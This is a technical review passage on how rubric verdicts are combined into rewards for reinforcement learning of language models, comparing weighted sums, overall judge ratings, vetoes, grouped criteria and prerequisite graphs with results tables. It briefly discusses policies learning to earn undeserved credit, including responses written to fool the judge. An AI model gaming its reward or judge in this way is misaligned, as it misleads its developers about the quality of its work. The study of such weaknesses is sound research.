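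Asking for all verdicts in one call seems to affect small judges most. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained two small policies, of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Using a single call lowered the judges' accuracy, measured against verdicts from three stronger models, in seven of eight settings. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also marked more criteria as met, especially in the first and middle parts of the rubric, so the order of the criteria affected the reward. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less.

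The choice between separate and single calls affected the trained policies less than it affected the verdicts. Separate calls led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the small judge, one policy scored 0.266 on a medical test after training with separate calls and 0.239 with single calls. With GPT-OSS-20B and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods scored within 0.005 of each other on all four tests. Single calls also produced more groups in which every answer received the same reward. Separate calls are probably worth the money for a small judge. A stronger judge can reasonably read the whole rubric at once, as long as the developer checks a sample of its verdicts against separate calls.

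### Yes or no, or a grade for each criterion

The judge can also award part of a criterion's weight instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The benchmark *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared both methods on long research reports. Agreement between judges and human graders, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 to 0.76 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 for verdicts with three levels. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a third level gives graders more ways to disagree.

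A less accurate grade may still be a more useful reward for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with grades from 0 to 10 for each criterion. Grades led to better average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, even though that judge's verdicts became less accurate in all four of its settings. The likely reason is that grades break ties. Two answers that half-meet a criterion would both get a "no" under yes-or-no scoring, but one may get a grade of 4 and the other a 6, which gives GRPO a difference to reinforce. The gains were small, and grades could also lead GRPO to reinforce differences that are only noise.

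HealthBench's instructions ask the judge to write an explanation before its verdict. In the same experiments, however, putting the verdict first gave the best average in 12 of 16 settings, with the clearest advantage for the 3-billion-parameter judge. The researchers suggest that a weak judge writes a wrong explanation and then follows it.

### Robust Rubric Rewards

The most developed of these designs uses code to judge as many criteria as possible and changes the sum so that meeting easy criteria can't make up for missing essential ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei describe it in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). They built it for models that answer questions about images, such as charts, documents and geometry problems. Each criterion is either essential or additional and has a weight from 1 to 3. The rubrics in the data they used to train their judge have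 about three criteria each, and code can check 61 per cent of those criteria.

When code can check a criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The programs handle text, mathematical expressions, times, lists and positions in an image. The 780 mEq in the bicarbonate rubric could be checked this way. "About 150 mEq" would need an added tolerance, because the program for expressions accepts only mathematically equal values. The same model judges the remaining criteria, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1, and returns the copied values and scores for the whole rubric in a single reply.

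Yu and colleagues also withhold the image from this model, because a judge given the image may work out the answer itself and credit a response that never states it. When a program will do the checking, they withhold the target too, so the model can't copy it. One question asked which part of a power station uses coal and water to make steam. The response described "the main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. The extracting model found no answer in it, so the program gave 0, while an ordinary judge gave full credit.

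To test these precautions, the researchers took 1,000 regular responses and built 1,000 faulty ones. The table gives the judge's accuracy on regular responses and its false-positive rate on three kinds of faulty response, all in per cent.

| Setting | Regular responses, accuracy | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
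| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Nothing hidden | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No checks by code | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The code checks reduce undeserved credit on faulty responses, but a test on regular responses alone would have shown no benefit from them. The reduction matters in training because a policy can repeat whatever earns undeserved credit. Even with the checks, 18 per cent of deliberate attempts to gain such credit succeeded. Extra training raised the judge's agreement with a vote of leading models from 71.7 to 95.0 per cent of criteria.

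Before adding up the scores, the method rescales them separately for each criterion within the group of answers. Suppose three answers transcribe a sign with similarity scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. All three pass, but the differences are too small to affect the total much, so the method stretches the scores to 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. If every answer fails, the stretched scores run only from 0 to 0.5, so that no failing answer gets full credit.

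Yu and colleagues then compute the weighted sum and apply a rule they call hierarchical aggregation. The reward becomes zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise the answer keeps its sum. Under the bicarbonate rubric, A now gets zero because it misses the essential dose, and B keeps its 14 points, so the ranking matches what the question asked for.

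The rescaling and the rule can produce odd results together. An answer with 95 per cent similarity on two essential transcriptions gets zero if other answers in its group did better on both, because each of its rescaled scores falls below 1. If every answer in a group fails an essential criterion to a different degree, the best of them receives exactly 0.5, which the rule treats as partial success.

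Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, on three public datasets. They compared their method with ordinary training on verifiable rewards and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Verifiable rewards | Robust Rubric Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
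| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The method scored higher on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The paper's discussion describes the gain on OpenMMR as the smallest, but by the paper's own figures it is the largest. For both methods, the researchers saved the model every 100 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are probably somewhat inflated. They also changed several things at once, including the criteria, the checks by code, the rescaling and the rule for essential criteria. They did not train a policy with a plain weighted sum and everything else unchanged, so the gain could come entirely from better verdicts rather than a better way of combining them.

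## Letting the judge give one overall score

A developer who distrusts the sum can instead use implicit aggregation, in which the judge decides how much each criterion matters in each case.

### What the judge receives and returns

Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the prompt, the answer and the list of criteria, each labelled as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. They ask it to consider all the criteria together and rate the answer's overall quality with a whole number from 1 to 10, based on how well the answer satisfies the rubric. The only other guidance is that an answer violating several criteria should score lower and one satisfying all of them should score higher. The judge doesn't have to explain its score.

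As a formula, the reward is

$$r(x, y) = f(x, y, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the labelled criteria and *f* is the judge. The weights and verdicts of the explicit formula are gone, because the judge does all the weighing. The researchers then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. A rating of 7 becomes 0.67 if 1 maps to 0 and 10 maps to 1, or 0.70 if they simply divide by 10. GRPO produces the same advantages either way, since it removes any constant offset or scaling factor.

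### Why this might work better than a sum

In the bicarbonate example, answer A explained everything except the dose, and answer B gave the dose with less explanation. Adding up the points put A ahead, 17 to 14. A judge that reads the question and the whole rubric together can detect that A omits the dose, and might rate A at 4 and B at 8. This ranking doesn't require anyone to find the right weight for the dose.

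The same flexibility helps when errors vary in seriousness. The insulin rubric deducts 8 points for any fabricated clinical information, so an answer that does all four useful things but invents a fact scores 14 out of 22, or 0.64. That may be reasonable if the model made up the year in which a drug was approved. It is much too generous if the model made up a starting dose, because a patient who follows the advice could be badly hurt, and reassurance about needles would not make up for that. An overall judge can give the two answers very different scores.

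Overlapping criteria also distort the reward less when the judge gives one overall score. In the bicarbonate rubric, a sum counts the same work twice, once for the formula and once for the multiplication, but a judge can recognise the overlap and count it once.

Finally, nobody has to tune weights. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much the importance labels matter, using rubrics that o3-mini wrote for HealthBench prompts. Removing the labels raised the trained policy's score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. The content of the criteria seems to matter more than their stated importance. This suggests that a judge can manage without weights, but also that imperfect weights in a sum may do little harm.

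These advantages depend on the judge weighing the criteria sensibly. The instructions don't include a rule that missing an essential criterion is decisive, and the line about violating several criteria could even lead the judge to count violations, which would bring back a rough version of the sum.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiment

Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of aggregation by training policies with each. They collected 20,166 medical and 20,625 scientific questions from public datasets, counting those held back for validation, and chose the scientific questions to match the subjects in GPQA-Diamond. They trained each policy with GRPO for 300 steps in the set-up described earlier, with Qwen2.5-7B writing 16 answers to each prompt and GPT-4o-mini scoring them.

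The researchers tested the medical policies on HealthBench, with one answer per conversation. For GPQA-Diamond, they ran each model ten times with the answer options in different orders and averaged the accuracy. The paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, and a summary of Gunjal and colleagues' conference version on the website Paper Notes lists these overall scores, in per cent:

| Policy or training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
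|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 7.7 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard instruction-tuned version | 22.7 | 35.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Score from 1 to 10, judge sees a reference answer | 28.9 | 36.5 |
| Four generic criteria, explicit aggregation | 12.5 | 31.7 |
| Rubric for each question, explicit aggregation | 29.7 | 36.9 |
| Rubric for each question, implicit aggregation | 31.2 | 37.6 |

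Implicit aggregation scored highest on both tests, but it beat explicit aggregation by only 1.5 points on HealthBench (a relative gain of about 5 per cent) and 0.7 points on GPQA-Diamond (about 2 per cent).

The abstract of Gunjal and colleagues' paper gives much larger figures, "up to 31%" on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. Those are gains over the judge that had no rubric, so they measure the combined effect of the rubric and the overall score. The table gives 22 and 8 per cent for the same comparison, so the 31 per cent probably comes from other scores. Scale AI's summary gives a third figure, 28 per cent, based on earlier results in which the score on the 1,000-conversation test rose from 24.9 to 31.9. None of these percentages compares implicit with explicit aggregation.

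Most of the improvement on HealthBench came from adding a rubric. Summing the verdicts on its criteria raised the score from 25.5 to 29.7, and letting the judge weigh the criteria instead added another 1.5 points.

A gap that small could be due to chance. The confidence intervals for GPQA-Diamond cover repeated tests of the same trained model, but not how much the score would change if the model were trained again. The paper also gives two scores, 35.9 and 37.2, for what seems to be the same set-up on HealthBench, with o3-mini writing rubrics from reference answers. If these are repeat runs, chance alone can produce a difference of 1.3 points.

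The comparison may also have put explicit aggregation at a disadvantage. The researchers tried only one set of hand-chosen weights, and others might have done better. The inconsistent treatment of pitfalls may have caused the sum to reward some omissions, whereas a judge that reads "Pitfall" in front of "Does not mention" would probably treat the omission as a fault. In that case, part of the 1.5 points would come from the judge's ability to interpret a badly worded rubric, which is useful in practice, rather than from better weighing of the criteria.

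HealthBench judges criteria separately and adds up the points, which should suit a policy trained in the same way, but the policy trained on overall scores still did slightly better. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in the HealthBench test, so every trained policy could have scored higher by learning what that model tends to reward.

A policy trained on four generic criteria scored 12.5, about half the score of a policy trained on an overall rating with no rubric. One reason may be that the criteria were too broad to separate the answers well. Four equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts allow only five different rewards, and most fluent answers probably pass or fail the same criteria.

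### Rubrics and small judges

Gunjal and colleagues also used overall scores in their test with deliberately worsened medical answers, where rubrics helped the smallest judges most. HealthBench contains 4,203 prompts that come with an ideal answer vetted by clinicians. For each, OpenAI's o3 planned a way to make the answer worse, wrote the altered version and listed what it had added and removed. It might delete the timing of a dose, leave out a safety warning, insert outdated advice or make the tone dismissive. People then checked that each altered answer was clearly worse but still coherent. After prompts used in other experiments were excluded, 3,027 pairs remained.

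The judges rated both answers in each pair from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted how often the vetted answer got the higher rating. With rubrics, the small judges rated the vetted answer higher almost as often as the large ones did. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less than those written with one.

This measure also favours judges that use more of the scale. A judge that gives both answers an 8 gets the pair wrong, so a rubric can raise accuracy just by helping the judge distinguish the answers enough to avoid a tie. The advantage of reference-based rubrics may be somewhat inflated, because the reference was probably the vetted answer. If so, the rubric was based partly on one of the two answers it was used to score.

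All the judges in this test gave overall ratings, so it shows that a rubric improves such ratings but says nothing about whether they are better than sums. A second experiment measured the effect on training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with four different judges on medical questions, once with a rubric and once without. The trained policies scored as follows, in per cent:

| Judge | Overall score with rubric | Overall score without rubric | Gain |
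|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7 | 22.0 | 4.7 |

The smallest judge gained most from the rubric and ended up second. But the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the table doesn't show a steady relationship between a judge's size and how much a rubric helps. Gunjal and colleagues also conclude that rubrics make results more consistent across judges, but the difference is very small: the policies trained with rubrics range over 2.9 points and the others over 3.4.

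The rubric seems to compensate for a very weak judge, at least in this one comparison. The researchers attribute this to splitting the evaluation into yes-or-no criteria. That explanation fits explicit aggregation better, because here the judge reads the criteria but doesn't have to give a verdict on any of them. A simpler explanation is that the rubric contains medical knowledge that the 7-billion-parameter judge lacks.

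### Nobody can see the weighing

If the judge gives answer A a 6, a developer cannot tell whether it took off points for the missing dose, awkward phrasing or both. Overall ratings also don't reveal systematic errors like those Mahmoud and colleagues found with half-met criteria.

A developer can recover some of this information by asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion for a sample of answers, though the judge may assess the criteria differently when it gives an overall rating. The developer can also delete one element from an answer, such as the dose, and have the judge rate it again. The change in the rating estimates how much that element counted. The explicit formula gives this number without extra calls, whereas estimating it takes many, and the estimate may not hold for the next prompt.

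Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that collapsing many criteria into one number makes it hard for a policy to learn which part of an answer earned the reward. This is true, but judging each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum has the same problem, because ordinary GRPO uses only the total. The separate verdicts do help the developer find the fault.

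A sum has the advantage of responding to every criterion. In a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more raises the sum by about 3 per cent of its range. One step on a scale from 1 to 10 is 11 per cent of the range, so an overall judge may give the same rating before and after the improvement. If so, training doesn't reward the improvement. Long rubrics are also harder for the judge to apply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that, with the criteria unchanged, replacing a sum with an overall score reduced the harm from training considerably in medicine but only slightly in science, where long lists of demanding criteria seemed to overload the judge.

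Motwani and colleagues address this problem by training on one criterion at first and adding another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so for a while the policy can learn what satisfies that criterion in particular. They tested this with Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, using 13 general criteria and adding one every 50 steps. The score rose 13.4 per cent over the original model, compared with 8.3 per cent when the judge rated the whole rubric at once. This supports their objection, but the schedule also changes the target during training, which could explain the gain by itself.

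### Ties on a ten-point scale

With only ten possible ratings, some answers in a group of 16 must tie. Judges tend to use only a few ratings, so all 16 can easily tie, which wastes the group. By contrast, the six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric can produce 21 different totals.

GRPO can also turn a small difference in ratings into a large difference in advantages. Suppose 15 answers get a 7 and one gets an 8. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is small here, so the answer rated 8 receives an advantage of +3.9 and the others −0.3. The advantages would be the same if the ratings were 1 and 10. If the judge could have given any of the answers either a 7 or an 8, training strongly reinforces whichever one happened to get the 8.

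The problem is worse if the judge can only pass or fail the answer as a whole. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all the criteria into one yes-or-no verdict, all the answers in a group received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups.

Sums can also produce ties, because different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*). Under the bicarbonate rubric, an answer that gives only the formula and one that gives only the dose both earn 5 points. The second is far more useful, and a judge giving one overall score could give them different scores.

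Shahriari and colleagues keep the separate verdicts but replace the fixed points with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing. The model estimates how strongly each verdict separates better answers from worse ones among the policy's current attempts, and updates these estimates during training. With Qwen3.5-4B, this method raised the average score across four datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO, and it almost matched ordinary GRPO when the judge checked only half of the criteria. The model assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric covers both accuracy and kindness. Still, the result weakens one argument for implicit aggregation, because a formula can also avoid hand-tuned weights.

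Another way to avoid ties is to have the judge compare answers instead of rating them. Motwani and colleagues' judge reads two answers at a time and picks the better one. In a group of *G* answers, each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{ij}$$

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the judge prefers answer *i* to answer *j* and 0 otherwise. An answer that beats five of the seven others gets 5/7, or 0.71. These rewards do not measure whether the group as a whole is good or bad, but GRPO does not use that information.

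The researchers tested comparisons and the gradual introduction of criteria separately in creative writing. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred the trained policy's stories to those of the original Qwen3-4B:

| What the judge considers | Rates each answer | Compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric at once | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one at a time | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs improved results by 12 points with the whole rubric and by 18 with the gradual schedule. When the judge rated each story separately, the schedule didn't help, although it did on HealthBench. For fiction, the separate ratings therefore seem to have been a bigger problem than using one judgment for the whole rubric. Comparing pairs lets a developer keep implicit aggregation and avoid many of its ties, but it requires more calls. Eight answers need eight ratings or 28 comparisons, and 16 answers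 need 16 ratings or 120 comparisons.

### The return of general biases

In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the criteria but rates "overall quality", so the usual preferences for length and polish can still affect its score. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions don't tell it to ignore length. If confident prose raises a rating from 7 to 8 regardless of content, a policy can learn to write confidently.

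Motwani and colleagues observed something like this. When they trained Qwen3-4B on overall ratings of its stories, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. The trained model repeated phrases more often and occasionally inserted words from other languages. They blame biases in the judge and a fixed scale on which the policy had nearly reached the top. But they did not train a policy on a plain sum of separate verdicts for comparison, so the experiment can't show that overall ratings are more vulnerable than sums.

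Judging each criterion separately has its own biases, such as accepting a vague mention as enough, and adding up the verdicts can reward a long answer for touching on every criterion. A judge giving one overall score can mark the same answer down because its advice is hard to find. Which method is harder to exploit therefore depends on whether the judge is more easily misled about the whole answer or about its parts, which can vary with the judge and the subject.

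Scale AI concludes in its summary of the experiment that it is better to trust a capable judge than a simple formula for complex tasks. Gunjal and colleagues write more cautiously in the paper that the choice depends on the application, which is the better reading of a 1.5-point difference from one small policy. A company that has to explain to a hospital why its model's score fell has good reason to collect a separate verdict on each criterion, even if an overall score would train a slightly better model.

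## Making criteria depend on one another

A third approach keeps the separate verdicts but makes the credit for some criteria depend on others, so that an answer can't make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. In the bicarbonate example, answer A would no longer get full credit for its careful working, because it doesn't state a dose. The methods differ mainly in how much credit an answer loses when it fails one criterion.

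### Vetoes on the whole reward

The harshest rule is a veto. A developer marks some criteria as mandatory, and an answer that fails any of them receives zero. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that handle banking tasks, uses this formula:

$$r = G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the answer passes criterion *i* and 0 if not, *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight, and *G* is 1 if the answer passes every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise.

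Suppose a developer makes the two essential bicarbonate criteria, the formula and the dose, mandatory. The weights add up to 23 if avoiding the pitfall earns its one point. Answer A drops from 18/23 (0.78) to zero, while Answer B, which gives the dose but skips much of the working, keeps its 15/23 (0.65). Yu and colleagues apply a stricter veto of this kind to essential criteria, and add another for faults such as repetition loops and mixed languages.

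Some of the code in *Bank-World* implements the veto by subtracting 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and then raising negative results to zero. The outcome is the same because the weighted fraction never exceeds 1. In training, a developer might do better to leave the negative scores as they are. Answers that fail a mandatory criterion would still never score above answers that pass them all, but they could be ranked against each other, whereas raising negative results to zero gives them all the same score.

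### Groups that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a milder rule, ProRubric, which divides a rubric into two to five groups. A group earns its full weight if the answer satisfies everything in it, and nothing otherwise. Let *q*ᵢ be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. The score of group *k*, its weight and the reward are

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_k W_k s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

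where *I*ₖ is the set of criteria in the group. The product is zero as soon as one *q*ᵢ is zero. If every criterion had its own group, the formula would be an ordinary sum that credits avoided pitfalls. If all the criteria shared one group, every one of them would be mandatory.

As an example, the bicarbonate rubric can be split into two groups of criteria. The treatment group contains the formula, the dose, the reason for a partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall, with weights 5 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 15. The working group contains the multiplication, the remark about the base deficit and the use of the patient's data, with weights 3 + 2 + 3 = 8. A third answer, C, gives the right dose and all the working but doesn't explain why the first correction is partial or mention the risks of correcting too fast.

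| Answer | What it leaves out | Plain sum | Veto | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The dose | 18/23 = 0.78 | 0 | 8/23 = 0.35 |
| B | The working | 15/23 = 0.65 | 15/23 = 0.65 | 15/23 = 0.65 |
| C | The reason and the risks | 18/23 = 0.78 | 18/23 = 0.78 | 8/23 = 0.35 |

Grouping puts B ahead of A, which is the right order for a question about a dose. But it also gives C, which states the correct dose, the same score as A, which states none. Individual weights no longer matter inside a group, so violating the pitfall, which was worth one point in the sum, now loses 15 points.

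The result also depends on which group each criterion is in. If the developer moved the reason and the pitfall into the group with the working, the groups would have weights of 10 and 13. A, the answer without a dose, would then again score higher, with 13/23 to B's 10/23.

### Failure clauses

A product penalises only the faults that the criteria mention. If no criterion forbids ordering a needless high-risk test, or putting the advice to call an ambulance after two pages of background, neither fault lowers the score. ProRubric therefore ends the description of each group with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. For the treatment group above, a suitable clause would be that the answer fails if it presents 780 mEq as the amount to give in the first four hours.

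Before training starts, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigns each of a prompt's criteria to exactly one group. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph describing what a good answer achieves and what makes an answer fail. During training, the judge returns one verdict for each paragraph. The method never computes the product, so the requirement that every criterion in a group must hold depends on how carefully the judge applies the paragraph.

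One published example starts from a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the emergency | 59 | omits urgent evaluation, or omits advice not to eat or drink |
| Discusses possible causes | 118 | lists only harmless causes, or states one definite diagnosis |
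| Describes the expected tests | 36 | omits CT scans of both regions |
| Communicates clearly | 20 | uses unexplained jargon, or ends without a safety summary |

An answer that sends the patient to hospital at once but forgets the advice about food and drink loses all 59 points, the same as an answer that tells the patient to wait. This is a harsh penalty for omitting a secondary detail. Groups can also still compensate for one another, because the reward is a sum across them. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three groups earns 174/233, or 0.75, while one that satisfies only the emergency group earns 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that their method reduces the number of units that can offset one another but does not remove compensation. In this example, it would have been sensible to add a veto on the emergency group.

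### What a criterion is worth inside a group

Under a plain sum, improving on a criterion always raises the expected reward at the same rate, which is the criterion's share of the total weight. A policy therefore gains most from whichever criteria are easiest to learn. Grouping changes the rate. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the policy satisfies criterion *i*, and the probabilities are independent, then

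$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

So a criterion's value equals its group's share of the total weight times the chance that the group's other criteria are all met. Suppose a policy applies the bicarbonate formula in 90 per cent of its answers, gives the reason in 80 per cent, avoids the pitfall in 90 per cent and states the right dose in only 30 per cent. Stating the dose 10 percentage points more often raises the expected reward by 0.1 × 15/23 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.042, about twice the 0.022 it would add under the sum. The same improvement on the formula adds 0.014 instead of 0.022, so the policy gains most by improving the criterion it meets least often.

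The criteria are not fully independent, since an answer that explains the partial correction will usually mention the risks too. The formula also has the drawback that a weak policy rarely earns the group's credit. If the policy satisfies each of the four treatment criteria only 20 per cent of the time, the formula gives a 0.16 per cent chance that an answer satisfies all four, and a 1.3 per cent chance that at least one of eight answers to the prompt does. Adding the criteria's scores instead would reward each partial improvement.

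### Prerequisite graphs

A group treats its criteria as equals, but many dependencies run in only one direction. A medical rubric might award points for explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, and further points for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to have caused the symptoms. The conclusion deserves little credit without the explanation, but the explanation is useful on its own. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such dependencies as a graph, with an arrow from each parent criterion to the child criterion that depends on it. The paper uses the term "false credit propagation" for the error a plain sum makes when it counts a credit or penalty even though the condition justifying it is absent.

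Each arrow has a type, and each type has a retention factor λ, the fraction of the child's credit that remains if the parent fails:

- A weak prerequisite retains 0.6. An answer that suggests warm compresses without first identifying a muscle strain loses some credit for the suggestion.
- A strong prerequisite retains 0.2, as in the potassium example.
- An activation retains nothing, because the parent determines whether the child applies at all.

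The judge estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that each criterion holds. The method then works through the graph from parents to children and computes an adjusted probability

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

These adjusted values replace the verdicts in a HealthBench-style weighted sum. Suppose the judge gives the potassium conclusion a probability of 0.9 but the supporting fact only 0.1. The conclusion then counts as 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. If the fact also has a probability of 0.9, the conclusion counts as 0.83. The retention factors let the developer reduce the credit for a conclusion when its support is doubtful, without removing that credit entirely.

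An activation arrow can remove a deserved penalty when the child is a negative criterion. In an example from the instructions for building the graph, the parent is met if the answer mentions that the patient is pregnant, and the child is met if it recommends a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy. With a retention factor of zero, an answer that recommends the medicine without mentioning the pregnancy avoids the penalty. If the mention adds 5 points and the recommendation subtracts 10, that answer gets 0, while one that mentions the pregnancy and still recommends the medicine gets −5. A judge could prevent this by marking the parent as met whenever the prompt mentions the pregnancy, but the criterion's wording doesn't require that.

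The direction of the arrows also affects compensation. In the bicarbonate rubric, the natural arrows run from the formula to the multiplication to the dose, because the dose is the conclusion. Answer A lacks only the dose, so with these arrows it would lose only the 5 points for that criterion. Putting B ahead would require making the dose a strong prerequisite for everything except the formula. A would then earn 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.4 points out of 22, or 0.34, against B's 0.64. A graph that follows the order of the reasoning may therefore let an answer score well even when it fails the criterion that matters most to the user.

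### Results with prerequisite graphs

Lv and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B draw a graph for each rubric. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, changing only how they converted the verdicts into a reward. The scores are averages across medical, writing and legal benchmarks over three training runs, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
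|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Plain sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Graph, a failed parent removes all the child's credit | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with retention factors | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The graph scored 6 to 7 points higher than the plain sum, while repeated runs varied by less than one point. It also scored higher when GPT-4.1 graded the medical answers under HealthBench's official protocol, even though that protocol uses a plain sum. People compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method produced them, and preferred the graph's answers in 73 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

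Rewriting the criteria produced more than half of the gain. The rewrite adds the condition to the child criterion's text, so that the potassium conclusion counts only if the answer also explains the normal level, and it needs no new formula. The choice of arrows also matters, because a graph with the same number of arrows between randomly chosen criteria did slightly worse than no graph. In a check of 180 arrows, people accepted 91.7 per cent as real dependencies, but nobody counted the dependencies that the model had missed.

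The poor result for all-or-nothing arrows seems to contradict ProRubric, whose all-or-nothing groups led to better medical answers than a plain sum. The results may differ because ProRubric's judge reads a whole group and gives one verdict, whereas Lv and colleagues removed credit according to separate and often noisy verdicts. Their gate also seems unusually strict. Even where the judge had scored both parent and child at 0.5 or higher, the gate kept only 19 per cent of the child's credit on average. Other failed parents may explain part of this, but 70 per cent of the dependent criteria have only one parent. A better-built gate might have done at least as well as the plain sum.

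*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found much less benefit from changing the formula. It kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the weights and the hierarchy, and neither produced consistent improvements. However, it tested rubrics as a way to evaluate answers, not as a reward. Ordinary answers may seldom miss an essential criterion while collecting many easy points, so most formulas rank them similarly. A policy in training can learn to produce that combination, which makes the choice of formula matter more.

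### Diminishing returns and interactions

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, combine several such rules in a system built at Ant Group. They describe the rules in words rather than formulas, so the calculations here are only illustrations. One is a veto, which they apply to criteria that detect exploits and to some others.

Another rule gives diminishing returns for improving one aspect of an answer. Taking the square root of each aspect's score would do this, since moving from 0 to 0.25 would then add as much as moving from 0.25 to 1. The rule discourages a policy from concentrating its credit in one aspect, but it doesn't protect an essential criterion. If the bicarbonate treatment and the working are the two aspects and the pitfall is left out, A has 9 of 14 points for treatment and all 8 for working, while B has all 14 for treatment and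 none for working. Square roots raise A from 0.77 to 0.87 and leave B at 0.64, which widens A's lead even though B should rank higher.

The system can also model interactions between pairs of criteria. For two criteria, a simple version is

$$r = w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + w_{12}\, c_1 c_2$$

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1 if the answer meets the criteria. A positive *w*₁₂ makes the two worth more together than apart, and a negative one makes them worth less. This small formula also covers the methods above. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are zero, the criteria form a ProRubric group. If only *w*₂ is zero, the second criterion earns credit only when the first holds, which is an activation. The drawback is the number of weights, because a rubric with 30 criteria has 435 pairs.

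The last rule stretches differences between high scores, where answers from a good policy tend to cluster. Squaring the scores, for example, widens the gap between 0.8 and 0.9 from 0.10 to 0.17. This serves the same purpose as refining a rubric with pairs of excellent answers, but it can only enlarge differences already in the judge's scores, including mistaken ones.

Training with the full system raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's average on seven tests, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, from 65.3 to 70.5. The system also includes data selection, two training stages and a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics, so this gain is only weak evidence for the effect of these four rules.

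### The costs of dependence

Making criteria depend on one another leaves fewer possible rewards and therefore more ties. The two bicarbonate groups allow only four rewards (0, 8/23, 15/23 and 1), against 21 for a plain sum of the positive criteria. In the extreme case, a single pass-or-fail group for the whole rubric leaves most GRPO groups tied. Partial credit within each group helps, and ProRubric worked about as well when the judge gave each group one of four grades instead of a pass or fail. The benefit may come from the judge considering related criteria together, rather than from one failure erasing the group's credit.

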